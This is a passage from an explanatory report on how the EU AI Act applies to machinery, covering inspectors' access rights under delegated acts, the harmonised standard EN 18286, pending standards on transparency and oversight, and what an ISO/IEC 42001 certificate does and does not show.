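Inspectors may also lose some access. The delegated acts must reflect the Act's requirements on data, documentation, transparency, oversight and accuracy, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They are not required to reflect Annex VII or Article 74, which give notified bodies and authorities their rights to access training data, models and source code. The Commission may find it hard to add those rights, because its power is to add health and safety requirements for machinery. Without them, inspectors would have to rely on the powers in the Machinery Regulation.

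A single set of rules is a reasonable aim, and the loss of direct application need not make robots less safe. But a requirement for good training data is weak if the inspector has no clear right to examine the data. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticises the amendments as "more cosmetic than real". For machinery, however, losing these access rights would be a substantive change.

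### Harmonised standards

Companies can meet the Act's requirements without following a standard, but following a harmonised standard makes compliance much easier to show. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, authorities must presume that a system meeting it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider in any industry organises its work, and corresponds to Article 17 of the Act.

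None of the standards on transparency, logging or human oversight had reached this stage by then. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one document on all three, prEN 18229-1. Until the Official Journal cites a standard on transparency, the boiler maker and its notified body have to decide for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" means.

The gap also affects who inspects a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, Regulation 2026/1744 allows this only if the manufacturer also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. EN 18286 covers none of those articles, so applying it alone is not enough for self-assessment. If the other standards are late, more products will need to be assessed by a notified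 body.

The people who write these standards will largely decide what inspectors look for, and outsiders have found the process hard to follow. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

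Suppliers may offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. It shows that an auditor examined how the supplier manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, and found that it met the standard. This helps a buyer avoid suppliers that have no procedure for handling complaints or model changes.

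The certificate does not show that any particular component works. An auditor could confirm that the classifier's supplier follows its labelling procedure without noticing that the labels are wrong. The audited management systems that the Netherlands proposed for carmakers have the same weakness.

The certificate also does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, and European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 separately. That standard does create a presumption, but only for the quality management system, so it provides no more evidence about the classifier's miss rate.

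A buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check its scope, since it may cover only one office or product line. The supplier should also have a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and its reasons for leaving out others.
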